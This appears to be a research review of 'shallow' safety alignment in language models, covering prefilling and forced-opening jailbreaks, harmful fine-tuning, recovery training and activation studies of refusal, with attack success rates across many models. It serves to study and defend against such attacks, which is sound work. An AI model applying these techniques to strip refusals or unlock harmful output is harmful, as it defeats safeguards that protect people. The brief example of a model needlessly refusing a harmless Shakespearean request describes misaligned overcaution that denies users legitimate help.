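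Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains on fixed pairs of replies, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The rejected reply can be a full harmful answer, even one the model would rarely produce itself. But in *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut preference data short at various points and found that what distinguishes the preferred reply is often concentrated in its early tokens, so the data may still favour the opening.

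### Mathematical accounts of 2025 and 2026

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the covariance formula for harm instead of reward and focuses on the case where the covariance is zero. If the first $k$ tokens settle whether a reply is harmful, no later token can change the expected harm, so later positions receive no gradient. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. When harm is only partly settled, a token that resolves less uncertainty about harm receives a weaker signal. Young concludes that better optimisation or more data would not help, because a shallow model is the best solution to the usual objective.

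The theorem is sound, but it requires that the model never returns to safe output after a harmful start, and Llama-2 sometimes did. The signal after such a start would be small but not zero. The estimate of how divergence falls with position also assumes weak pressure against harm and separate parameters for each position, which transformers do not have.

An appendix to the paper drops the assumption of separate parameters and makes a testable prediction. Training on early positions will also make the aligned model differ from the base model at later positions, but it will not make the aligned model more likely to abandon a harmful answer it has begun. If this is right, a difference between the models late in a reply is not evidence of deeper safety.

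Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start instead from the base model's existing ability to continue a refusal, and explain how this ability weakens the training signal. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets about a hundredth of the push that a very improbable one gets. They prove that if every later token is nearly certain and the training steps are small enough, supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave the model's predictions at later positions close to the base model's.

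Real models are less certain of the next token than the theorem requires. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to the next token of harmful answers and refusals. The averages rose sharply after the first few positions but settled at around 0.5, which they treat as support for a weaker version of their assumption. At 0.5, the training signal is still half its maximum, so predictability can explain why the signal weakens at later positions but hardly why it would vanish.

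In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues blamed the structure of token-by-token training itself for safety training acting mainly on early tokens. They argued that early tokens get stronger gradients because they depend on less context and affect every later prediction, while the signal for later tokens decays. However, the main results measure the outcome of training, not the gradients. The claim about decay is also doubtful for transformers, which pass every position through the same number of layers.

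To find where learning was unfinished, Bach and colleagues looked for "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Harmful contexts had more of them than harmless ones, about 45 against 30 early in the reply and 35 against 25 later. Most of these tokens were line breaks, brackets and other formatting. Because probabilities add up to 1, any two models that differ must each favour some tokens, so the existence of base-favored tokens is not a sign of incomplete training. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the difference may come from the version change.

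In a more informative experiment, they next lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured more than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did, in proportion to the gap between the two models, while the Instruct model was writing. The success rate of attacks that forced the first four tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method would have had no effect if the two models had agreed after the opening, so the aligned model seems to have kept some tendency to refuse at later positions, but one too weak to prevail until the method amplified it. This counts against Young's prediction, unless the harm horizon lies beyond the fourth token. Scores on standard benchmarks mostly held steady, but many of those benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which would not show whether the method had damaged longer text.

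In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked how deep alignment should go. They modelled generation as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, and fine-tuning as a series of small changes to the chain's probabilities. If each change favours staying in a refusal, enough of them make the refusal almost permanent. In their worked example, this takes about 65 updates for a refusal state that starts with a 0.7 probability of persisting. Most of this conclusion follows directly from their assumptions, including that a model never moves from a refusal to harmful text. They do not address why ordinary training would be shallow.

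### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues tested the argument about missing data by adding such data to the training. They could not repeat Llama-2's alignment from scratch, so they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, none of them from the test sets. Each request came with a refusal from the chat model and a harmful answer from a copy whose safety training the team had undone. Half of the time, the team trained the model to refuse immediately. The rest of the time, they used safety recovery examples, in which the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also mixed in ordinary requests, with the model's original answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

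The success rate of forced openings of 5 to 40 tokens then fell from 42–57% to 2.8–4.5%. Late in harmful answers, the model diverged from the base model much more than before. Two attacks that force no text also became less effective. The success rate of optimised strings fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. On HEx-PHI, the success rate of an attack that tries many sampling settings and keeps the worst reply fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

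This is better evidence than the divergence curve, because the team deliberately changed behaviour at later positions and the model became harder to attack. It remains unclear whether the recovery examples caused the improvement or whether any extra refusal training would have helped. Lyu and colleagues later ran the missing control with the same safety data. They also tested placing the harmful text partway through a refusal instead of at the start of the reply. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of further training, for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

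| Further training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Within a refusal, 25 | Within a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate refusals only | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after harmful text at varied points | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on more ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable, so the harmful start in the recovery examples was essential. This fits the argument about missing data. It fits less well with the idea that later positions inherently receive a weak training signal, because a few hundred recovery examples were enough even though they place the refusal up to 100 tokens into the reply. Predictability explains the contrast better. A refusal is easy to predict once it has started, but it is very unlikely after the start of a harmful answer, so training on it there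 produces a large gradient.

Other teams obtained similar results on newer models. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, found that supervised training with recovery examples cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 54.7% to 7.1% on Llama-3-8B and from 34.6% to 1.0% on Gemma-2-2B. The trained models also diverged more from the originals, and more evenly across token positions. DPO reduced the rates only to 21.0% and 6.0%, and mainly changed the first few tokens. After a harmful start, it even made safe tokens less probable than in the original model, so penalising a harmful answer evidently does not teach a model what to write instead.

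Bach and colleagues tried a training method that penalises tokens that the base model favours. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reduced the success of forced openings from 23.0% to 0.5%, close to the 0.8% reached with recovery examples. The results varied more on newer models. Success fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-2, which most of the early experiments used, may have been unusually easy to repair.

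### What the recovery examples taught

Training of this kind can work without confirming the explanation behind it. Qi and colleagues' training examples break off a harmful answer, often in the middle of a sentence, and continue with a stock refusal, which they acknowledge does not produce coherent text. A model trained on such examples might learn to recognise harm wherever it appears, or it might learn something narrower, such as to refuse whenever a reply begins abruptly or breaks off. A test with forced openings might not show which of these it learned, because the test uses much the same kind of text as the training.

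The results with harmful text inside a refusal suggest something between the two. Recovery training included no examples of that arrangement, yet it lowered the attack success rate from 76.6% to 18.4% for the shorter passages, so the model had learned more than a response to one position. But attacks still succeeded several times as often as when the harmful text came first, and training on varied positions removed most of that gap.

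In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B model refused less often as the forced harmful text grew longer. After 500 tokens, five times the longest start in Qi and colleagues' examples, it refused within the next 50 tokens in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the ordinary version almost never did. A model that had learned to detect harm in general should have found the longer text easier to recognise as harmful.

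Starting the recovery-trained model's response with a harmless but interrupted opening would be a more direct test. If the model refused to continue an unfinished recipe, it would have learned to react to the interruption. Zhao and colleagues had a similar concern. They cut harmful answers at random points, so some of the openings contained nothing harmful yet, and they suspected that these could teach the model to switch to a refusal when none was needed.

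*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adopts a training method called RECAP, which makes that shortcut less useful. Half of the training examples begin with misleading reasoning supplied to the model. This reasoning leans towards compliance for harmful requests and towards needless refusal for harmless ones. The model must override it in both cases, so the presence of supplied text no longer indicates that it should refuse. RECAP also trains the model on states that ordinary sampling would miss, as the policy-gradient argument implies it should. However, the paper generates its test openings by the same procedure as its training openings, so success on them would not establish that the skill is general.

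Robustness to forced openings does not guarantee robustness to other attacks. Zhao and colleagues call it a reliable indicator, but recovery training only reduced the success rate of attacks spread over several turns of conversation from 52.1% to 51.1% on Llama-3-8B. Multi-turn attacks worked only 21.3% of the time on a version of that model trained by altering its internal activations, but forced openings still worked 33.8% of the time, far more often than on the recovery-trained model.

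### Watching safety training come undone

Qi and colleagues also trained in the opposite direction, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and measuring the effect at each token position. Without a prefilled opening, the rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and the model's probabilities changed most there.

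This would be expected if the aligned model gave the start of a harmful answer a very low probability and the rest a fairly high one. It supports the claim that the opening prevented much of the harmful behaviour. But the fine-tuning also seems to have changed the later tokens. Before it, forcing up to 40 tokens of a harmful answer produced harmful replies at most 57% of the time on the same benchmark. If six steps of fine-tuning had changed only the opening, the rate should have ended up near 57%, not at 87.9%. The fine-tuned model may have chosen more effective openings than the forced ones, but a change further into the reply is at least as likely.

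Harmless fine-tuning also weakened safety. Ten steps of training on database queries raised the harmful rate to 13.6%, and ten steps on conversation summaries raised it to 22.1%. After more than 600 steps, the rates were only slightly higher, at 14.9% and 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest that refusals weakened as a side effect of the model unlearning its cheerful stock openings. A large early gradient is therefore not enough by itself to show where safety training acted.

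### Holding the opening in place

If a change to the opening destroys safety, preventing the change should preserve it. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning objective with a separate constraint for each position:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

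Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the objective multiplies the gradient at each position by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

The weight starts at 1 and falls as the new model makes a token more probable than the aligned model did. Once training has made a token ten times as probable, the weight is about 0.89 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1, but only about 0.02 if $\beta_t$ is 2. The team used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest, which in effect let the later tokens change freely.

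After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time with this constraint and 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. Setting $\beta_t$ to 0.1 for every token gave almost no protection, with a harmful reply rate of 86.2%, so the stronger constraint on the first five tokens was responsible for the protection. Part of the benefit depended on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this, the constrained Llama-2 model gave harmful replies 29.1% of the time.

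The experiment is good evidence that the opening of a reply controls what happens in ordinary use, but weaker evidence about where the original safety training acted. Even a base model becomes mostly safe when its reply begins with a few words of refusal, so preserving those words would protect almost any model, including one whose safety training had reached every position. The experiment would have been more decisive with a reverse condition that preserved the later tokens and let the opening change. In that condition, a model should have stayed fairly safe if its safety training was deep, but not if it was shallow.

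The reported rates also come from requests without a forced opening. The constraint protected the model's first five tokens, but the model still trained on the harmful answers after that point, and a forced opening would bypass the protected tokens.

Recovery training also gave some protection against fine-tuning, though less. After ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the recovery-trained Llama-2 gave harmful replies 55.2% of the time. After fine-tuning on conversation summaries, it did so 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the original chat model. Deeper refusals seem to hold up much better against accidental damage than against a deliberate attempt to remove them.

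### Costs to usefulness

Young's analysis implies that deeper safety training has a drawback, because a model that refuses at more positions has to move further from its base model. Recovery training reduced measured performance only slightly. Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after it. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, fell from 57.7% to 56.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 53.6% to 51.3% on Gemma-2-2B.

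Needless refusals did not increase on XSTest, which consists largely of harmless requests that sound dangerous: the refusal rate went from 40.9% to 39.6% in Zhao and colleagues' Llama model and from 14.0% to 12.8% in the Gemma model that Zhang and colleagues tested. DPO and a method that put extra weight on refusal words raised the rate on Llama-3-8B, to 45.6% and 44.0% respectively. XSTest does not prefill responses, so it would not reveal whether a model had become too quick to abandon harmless text.

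Constraining every token, with $\beta_t$ set to 2 at all positions, almost eliminated the effect of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-2, but it also kept the model from learning much from useful data. After training on school mathematics problems, the model solved 2.1% of them, compared with 37.4% when only the opening had a strong constraint and 41.7% with no constraint.

Some later methods are designed to confine the change to harmful requests. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models to work through the safety of a request, and reports that the trained models diverge greatly from the base model throughout replies on safety data but very little on general data. Qi and colleagues' curve lacked this comparison with harmless text. High divergence could still reflect a new style of reasoning as well as safer behaviour.

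Others begin earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to continue whatever text it is given. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the pretraining text and tested the resulting base models before any fine-tuning. The attack success rate fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a second version. A base model's readiness to continue harmful text therefore depends partly on its data. The paper also found that SafeLM, a comparison model, could be far too cautious. It refused a request for a Shakespearean account of a trip to Japan on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

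## Looking inside the model for where refusal fails

From 2024 on, researchers studied the activations of open models to learn what happens inside an ordinary aligned model when a forced opening stops it from refusing. Retraining can teach a model to refuse later in a reply, but it does not show how the original failure happens.

A transformer computes activations at every token position in each layer. Attention, the part of each layer that connects positions, lets a token's activations depend on those of earlier tokens. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. It can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. In activation patching, researchers test for a causal effect by changing an activation, often by copying in one from a different input, and seeing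 how the output changes. Attention knockout blocks attention from chosen tokens to chosen earlier ones.

### A signal that base models share

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted its average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones to get a direction in activation space. Erasing this direction made the models far less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. In Llama 3 8B, erasing it cut the share of replies with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%.

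Refusal now seems to involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between more refusals and more needless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work that found families of directions, each able to control refusal.

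Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction at every position in the prompt and the reply, so their main result does not locate refusal at any particular position. In a smaller experiment, they gave harmful and harmless requests to four base models and compared the activations at the last token with each chat version's refusal direction. The activations matched the direction closely for harmful requests but poorly for harmless ones, just as in the chat models. The base models did not refuse, so the signal seems to exist before safety training, which then connects it to refusing. That connection could be confined to the reply's first token or extend through the whole reply.

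They also examined one optimised string, of the kind Zou and colleagues had searched for, on a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters. The string strongly suppressed the refusal signal at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, while random strings of the same length did not. At least in this case, the string did more than elicit an agreeable opening, so its success is poor evidence about what an opening does by itself.

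### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. When a model had accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the template they resembled those for harmless requests it had accepted.

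To test whether the two signals had different effects, the team asked the models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. To call a request harmful, a model therefore had to give the more agreeable answer. Adding the harm signal to harmless requests moved Qwen2's answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal signal generally left them at "No". The harm signal apparently changed the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal signal mostly made it more likely to say no.

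Some of the other evidence for a separation is weaker because it comes from harmless requests that models refuse for sounding dangerous. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Alex Kwon describes drawing a similar conclusion from such requests, then withdrawing it because alarming words explained much of the apparent separation. When Kwon varied harm and alarming words separately on Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusal depended mainly on harm, and the model refused every harmful request with or without such words. The experiment with reversed answers is less exposed to this problem because it measures the effect of changing each signal.

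Zhao and colleagues found that optimised strings and role-play templates suppressed the refusal signal even when the harm signal stayed high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harm signal too. Fine-tuning on up to 400 harmful examples made the models accept harmful requests but barely changed their internal representation of how harmful those requests were. The team did not test forced openings, but its results narrow what shallow alignment could mean. A model can represent a request as harmful even if that representation only weakly affects what it writes.

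### A decision before the first token

The chat template accounts for part of that link. When Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens that follow a request, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% on Llama 2, from 98% to 81% on Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% on Llama 3. The requests themselves were unchanged, so the removed tokens must have contributed to the refusals.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied those tokens in six aligned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They copied activations from a run on a harmless request into a run on a harmful one, either at the request's tokens or at the template's. They then used a probe at the last position to estimate whether the model would comply. Patching a few attention heads at the template tokens moved the estimate a long way towards compliance, while patching the request tokens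 had much less effect in most of the models.

The experiment shows which tokens the models use when they are about to answer, but the models may have recognised harm before the template. By the time they answer, the template tokens already contain information from the harmful request, and patching the request's tokens leaves that information in place.

The team then patched the template's activations while the models wrote full replies. The models complied with harmful requests about as often as under established jailbreaks, and sometimes more often. Because the patch stayed in place throughout the reply, some of the effect may have come from later tokens that still used information from the template.

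These findings change how to interpret the first point of the divergence curve. Aligned and base models differ most at the first token of a reply, but in the aligned model much of the computation behind that difference seems to happen before that token, so the first token may only be where an earlier decision becomes visible in the output.

Changes to activations in the template cannot by themselves explain prefilling attacks. In a test on Llama 3 8B, Leong and colleagues found that successful jailbreak prompts reduced the harm signal throughout the template. A forced opening comes after the template, so it leaves those activations unchanged. If they would have led to a refusal, something in the next few tokens must prevent it.

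Information about harm also remains in the model after the reply begins. Probes the team trained on Llama 3 8B's template also recognised harmful text across the first 50 tokens of replies. The team used such probes to monitor replies and strengthened the harm signal whenever a probe detected harm. On Gemma 2 9B, this cut the success rate from 94% to 12% for an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

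### Restoring refusal after a forced opening

Kwon examined those next few tokens directly in a study published in July 2026. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an agreeable opening of four tokens cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. It was about as effective on three other models with up to 3.8 billion parameters. It was somewhat less effective on larger models, where refusals fell from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on Phi-3-medium (14 billion parameters).

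For the harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered, a probe at the end of the prompt gave an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The forced tokens come after the prompt and cannot affect this score, so a failure to recognise harm does not explain the compliance.

The harm reading also seems to have kept some influence after the opening. With a weaker, noncommittal opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29, and the harm score predicted which it would do somewhat better than chance. (The area under the curve was 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

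Kwon then tried to restore refusals by changing activations during the reply. Replacing the activation at the start of the reply with the average for harmful requests brought refusal back to 100%. This was the most dramatic result, but it means little because the average for harmless requests had the same effect. Apparently, any large disruption at that point stopped the model from continuing the forced text, and it refused instead.

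A gentler change added only the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. This restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size. When the direction came from one set of requests and was tested on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. The effect is therefore real but partial, and some of it comes simply from disturbing the model. A few random directions restored refusal more often than the harm direction did.

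The next test made the change at different points in the reply. The table also includes a separate experiment, explained below, that added the model's own refusing state.

| Where the signal was added | Refusals, harm signal | Refusals, refusing state |
|---|---|---|
| First position only | 9% | 13% |
| First half | 42% | 74% |
| Second half | 6% | not tested |
| Whole reply | 41% | 78% |

(With nothing added, the model refused about 3% of the time in the harm-signal test and almost never in the other. The second half received the harm signal at double strength.)

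The reply in this test was only 22 tokens long, four forced and 18 generated, so its first half was the forced opening and about seven more tokens. A signal in the second half left at most 11 tokens for a refusal to appear, which may have kept that figure low. The test did not measure what happens a hundred tokens into an answer.

Within those limits, the result shows that refusal depends on more than the first token. Adding the signal at one position was not enough to restore refusal, but adding it across about a third of the short reply was. The forced tokens had to be included, since adding the signal only to the tokens that the model generated restored refusal in at most 3% of cases. Refusal therefore seems to fail while the model is processing the opening, and the failure carries over to the tokens that follow.

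As in the behavioural tests, the result also depended on how far the opening committed the model to complying. The harm signal restored refusal in 86% of cases after a very short agreeable opening, but in only 6% to 12% after a longer one that promised detailed instructions. Random sampling also weakened the effect, from 50% to 21%.

To capture the model's refusing state, Kwon recorded its average activations while it replied normally to harmful requests and while it replied after the forced opening. Adding the difference between the two averages to the early part of new attacked replies restored refusal in 74% of cases, while a random change of the same size restored it in none. On Phi-3-mini, the method restored refusal in 69% of cases, compared with 2% for a random change.

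Those normal replies were refusals, so the recorded state probably includes traces of a refusal's wording as well as any decision behind it. Putting a model into the state of writing a refusal is a fairly direct way to make it refuse. But the same change raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%, so it did not force a refusal regardless of the request. The aligned model could still refuse after an agreeable opening if its activations were changed enough.

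The refusing state may have worked better than the harm direction because no single direction fully determines whether the model refuses. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe that used all of the activations predicted whether the model would refuse or comply with a score of about 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single direction. Switching off any one attention head did not reduce refusals. That finding is compatible with the 2024 result, because many heads can contribute to one direction, and erasing that direction everywhere removes all their contributions to it at once.

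### Cutting the reply off from its opening

These experiments showed where refusal could be restored, but not why an agreeable opening had prevented it. Safety training might have created a refusal mechanism that such an opening switches off. Or the model might just continue in the direction the opening sets, as any model that has learned to continue text would.

Kwon tested this by blocking attention from the first nine generated tokens to the forced opening. A control blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. Blocking a few tokens at random would not have been a fair comparison, because the opening received only about 8% of the attention while some template tokens received much more.

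The decisive step was to repeat the experiment on base models, which had no trained refusal. If the opening worked by switching off refusal, cutting the reply off from the opening should have made no particular difference in these models.

| Attention blocked | Aligned 1.5B, refusals | Aligned 1.5B, harmful content | Base 1.5B, harmful content | Base 7B, harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% | 64% | 68% |
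| To the opening, early in the reply | 24% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| To other prompt tokens, early in the reply | 1% | 50% | 64% | 66% |
| To the opening, later in the reply | 4% | 53% | 61% | 68% |

(All three models are versions of Qwen2.5. "Harmful content" means harmful step-by-step content, as counted by an automated rule.)

Compared with the control, blocking attention to the opening reduced harmful content by 32 percentage points in the aligned 1.5B model, 39 in its base model, and 36 in the 7B base model. The opening therefore influences the reply about as strongly without safety training as with it, which is good evidence that most of this influence comes from ordinary text continuation.

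Without access to the opening, the base models produced less harmful content because their text got worse, not because they became safe, whereas the aligned model sometimes refused. The base models are an imperfect control, because Orgad and colleagues found that pretrained Qwen models already refuse some harmful requests. But a slight tendency to refuse would not explain why the base models' harmful content depended so heavily on the opening.

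The knockout could not affect the first generated token, which the model computes from the last forced one, so it tests how the opening continues to influence a reply, not how that influence begins. It restored refusals in only about a quarter of cases on the aligned 1.5B model. Phi-3-mini gave almost the same result, 25% against 1% for the control. The aligned Qwen2.5-7B did not refuse more often, but its harmful content fell from 16% to zero.

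Safety training did leave a trace. When the knockout made the model less likely to continue complying, some of that probability went to tokens that begin a refusal. Kwon measured the share:

$$C = \frac{\text{rise in the probability of beginning a refusal}}{\text{fall in the probability of continuing to comply}}$$

$C$ was 0.24 for the aligned 1.5B model and 0.03 for its base model, an eightfold gap, but the probability of a refusal rose only slightly in both. The probability of continuing fell by 5.6 percentage points in the aligned model and 17 in the base model, so the probability of a refusal rose by about 1.3 points in the aligned model and 0.5 in the base model. Much of the gap in $C$ therefore comes from the smaller fall in the aligned model. $C$ also does not distinguish between the return of a suppressed refusal and a greater tendency of the aligned model to refuse once its continuation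 was disrupted.

The results were similar for the other main part of each layer, which processes each position separately. Removing the opening's influence from it early in the reply lowered the probability of complying by 21 points in the aligned model and 25 in the base model, but hardly raised the probability of refusing in either.

### Refusal signals in longer replies

*J-Anchor* extended the search to openings of up to 500 tokens. It tracked signals related to harm and refusal in aligned models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely. Both signals weakened as the models read further into a forced opening. By the end of the opening, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harm signal stayed above that level. The refusal signal then recovered more strongly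 in attacks that failed than in those that succeeded.

A signal can fade without causing the model to comply. Kwon had also seen a harm-related reading at the start of the reply drop from 2.80 to 0.22 after an agreeable opening, but it dropped further, to −0.82, when the forced words promised a fun fact. Such readings partly reflect the text at that position. *J-Anchor* measured its signals differently and compared them with those in ordinary harmless replies, but the wording of the opening could still explain some of the decline.

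Its intervention is stronger evidence. The method measures the harm and refusal signals at the assistant marker, before the attacker's text begins, and uses them to set a target for each request. It then strengthens the refusal signal wherever that signal is too low, both in the forced opening and in the text that follows. The table gives attack success rates on 313 harmful requests, including those for a control that applied the same kind of correction in random directions.

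| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short opening, no correction | 65.2% | 82.7% | 77.3% | 67.7% |
| Short opening, random directions | 49.5% | 0.3% | 45.4% | 34.5% |
| Short opening, refusal signal | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| 500 tokens, no correction | 90.4% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| 500 tokens, random directions | 80.5% | 0.3% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
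| 500 tokens, refusal signal | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

The refusal signal worked far better than random directions on Llama and both Qwen models. But random directions worked just as well on Gemma 4, so that result may reflect disruption, as the result of Kwon's first attempt to restore refusal did.

An aligned model can evidently stop complying hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer if something strengthens the right signal. This is consistent with the weak effect of the second half in Kwon's test, because *J-Anchor* also corrected the forced tokens. It never corrected one part of the reply alone, so its results don't show which positions mattered.

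It also leaves out the base-model control. Base models already contain something like the refusal direction and usually continue a refusal once one has begun, so the same correction might make a base model stop too. If it did, the success at 500 tokens would reflect an ability learned in pretraining rather than a late effect of safety training.

### How two explanations can both be partly right

According to the competing-objectives account of 2023, pretraining makes a refusal unlikely after eager agreement. As this account would predict, the base-model knockout shows that the opening keeps the reply on course even in models without safety training. The knockout does not test the other half of the account, which explains why a model agrees to write the opening, because prefilling supplies the opening for the model.

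Shallow alignment concerns how much safety training changed the later probabilities, and a strong influence from the opening doesn't show this. The small values used to calculate $C$ suggest that training added little tendency to refuse in the 1.5B model's first few generated tokens. In the 7B pair, however, the aligned model produced far less harmful content than its base model after the same opening, so training must have changed the later probabilities considerably more there.

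An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a base model begins a refusal 1% of the time at the first token, but only once in 100,000 times after an agreeable opening. Now suppose that safety training multiplies the odds of refusing by 10,000 at both positions:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 10{,}000 \approx 101 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.00001}{0.99999} \times 10{,}000 \approx 0.1$$

The aligned model would refuse about 99% of the time at the first token and about 9% of the time after the opening. A prefilling attack would usually avoid a refusal at that later point, even though training had multiplied the odds of refusal by the same factor at both positions. By the two-way formula, the divergence from the base model would also fall, from about 4.5 nats at the first token to 0.7 after the opening. If training had multiplied the later odds by only 100, as one would expect if alignment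 were shallow, the model would refuse after the opening about once in 1,000 times.

In real models, refusal probably fails both because the opening strongly influences the rest of the reply and because safety training is weaker after the opening, in proportions that vary from model to model. Kwon proposes separating the two effects by training matched models, one to refuse only at the start of a reply and one to refuse deeper into it, then repeating the knockout on both. If the depth of training matters, blocking the opening's influence on the rest of the reply should restore more refusals in the deeply trained model.

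## When refusing after a forced opening stops being a guide to depth, 2025 and 2026

The case for shallow alignment was based on findings that Llama-2 and Gemma differed from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of a reply, and that forcing those tokens often got past their refusals. Researchers have since tried forced openings on many newer models but have measured token probabilities on only a few of them. In those few, a model's behavior after a forced opening is a less reliable guide to what training changed.

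### Fifty open-weight models

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published the largest study of prefilling to date. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers, including versions of Llama 3 and 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.7. Their 179 harmful requests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They used 23 kinds of opening, none designed for a particular model. These ranged from simple agreement to text in the style of other documents, and a few were deliberately garbled.

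Every model was vulnerable. The team looked most closely at six large recent ones. With the most effective kind of opening for each model and five tries per request, the success rate was over 90% on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Instruct, 74% on GLM-4.7 and about 32% on Qwen3-Next Thinking. When a request counted as a success if any of the 115 openings worked, the rate was close to 100% on nearly all the models and 75% on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

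The models differed more when they wrote their own openings. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most consistently, while DeepSeek-R1 gave a seriously helpful answer to 83% of the requests in at least one of 115 attempts without a forced opening. A forced opening therefore has little refusal to overcome in DeepSeek-R1, and its high success rate on that model is weak evidence about where safety training acted.

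Success also depended heavily on the content of the opening. The three most effective kinds had average success rates between 67% and 74% across the six models, compared with 20% for a general offer of help. Some kinds worked well on one model and poorly on another. A low success rate can therefore result from an opening that didn't suit the model, rather than from safety training that reached further into the reply.

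Struppek and colleagues concluded that larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same family. But they compared sizes by whether any of the 115 openings worked, which hides most differences in robustness. If each opening had an independent 4% chance of success on every request, at least one would succeed on about 99% of requests, nearly the same as with a 40% chance.

Vulnerability did increase with model size in one family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking. The team suggested that the family's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, might be the reason. GPT-OSS has the same kind of design but showed no such trend.

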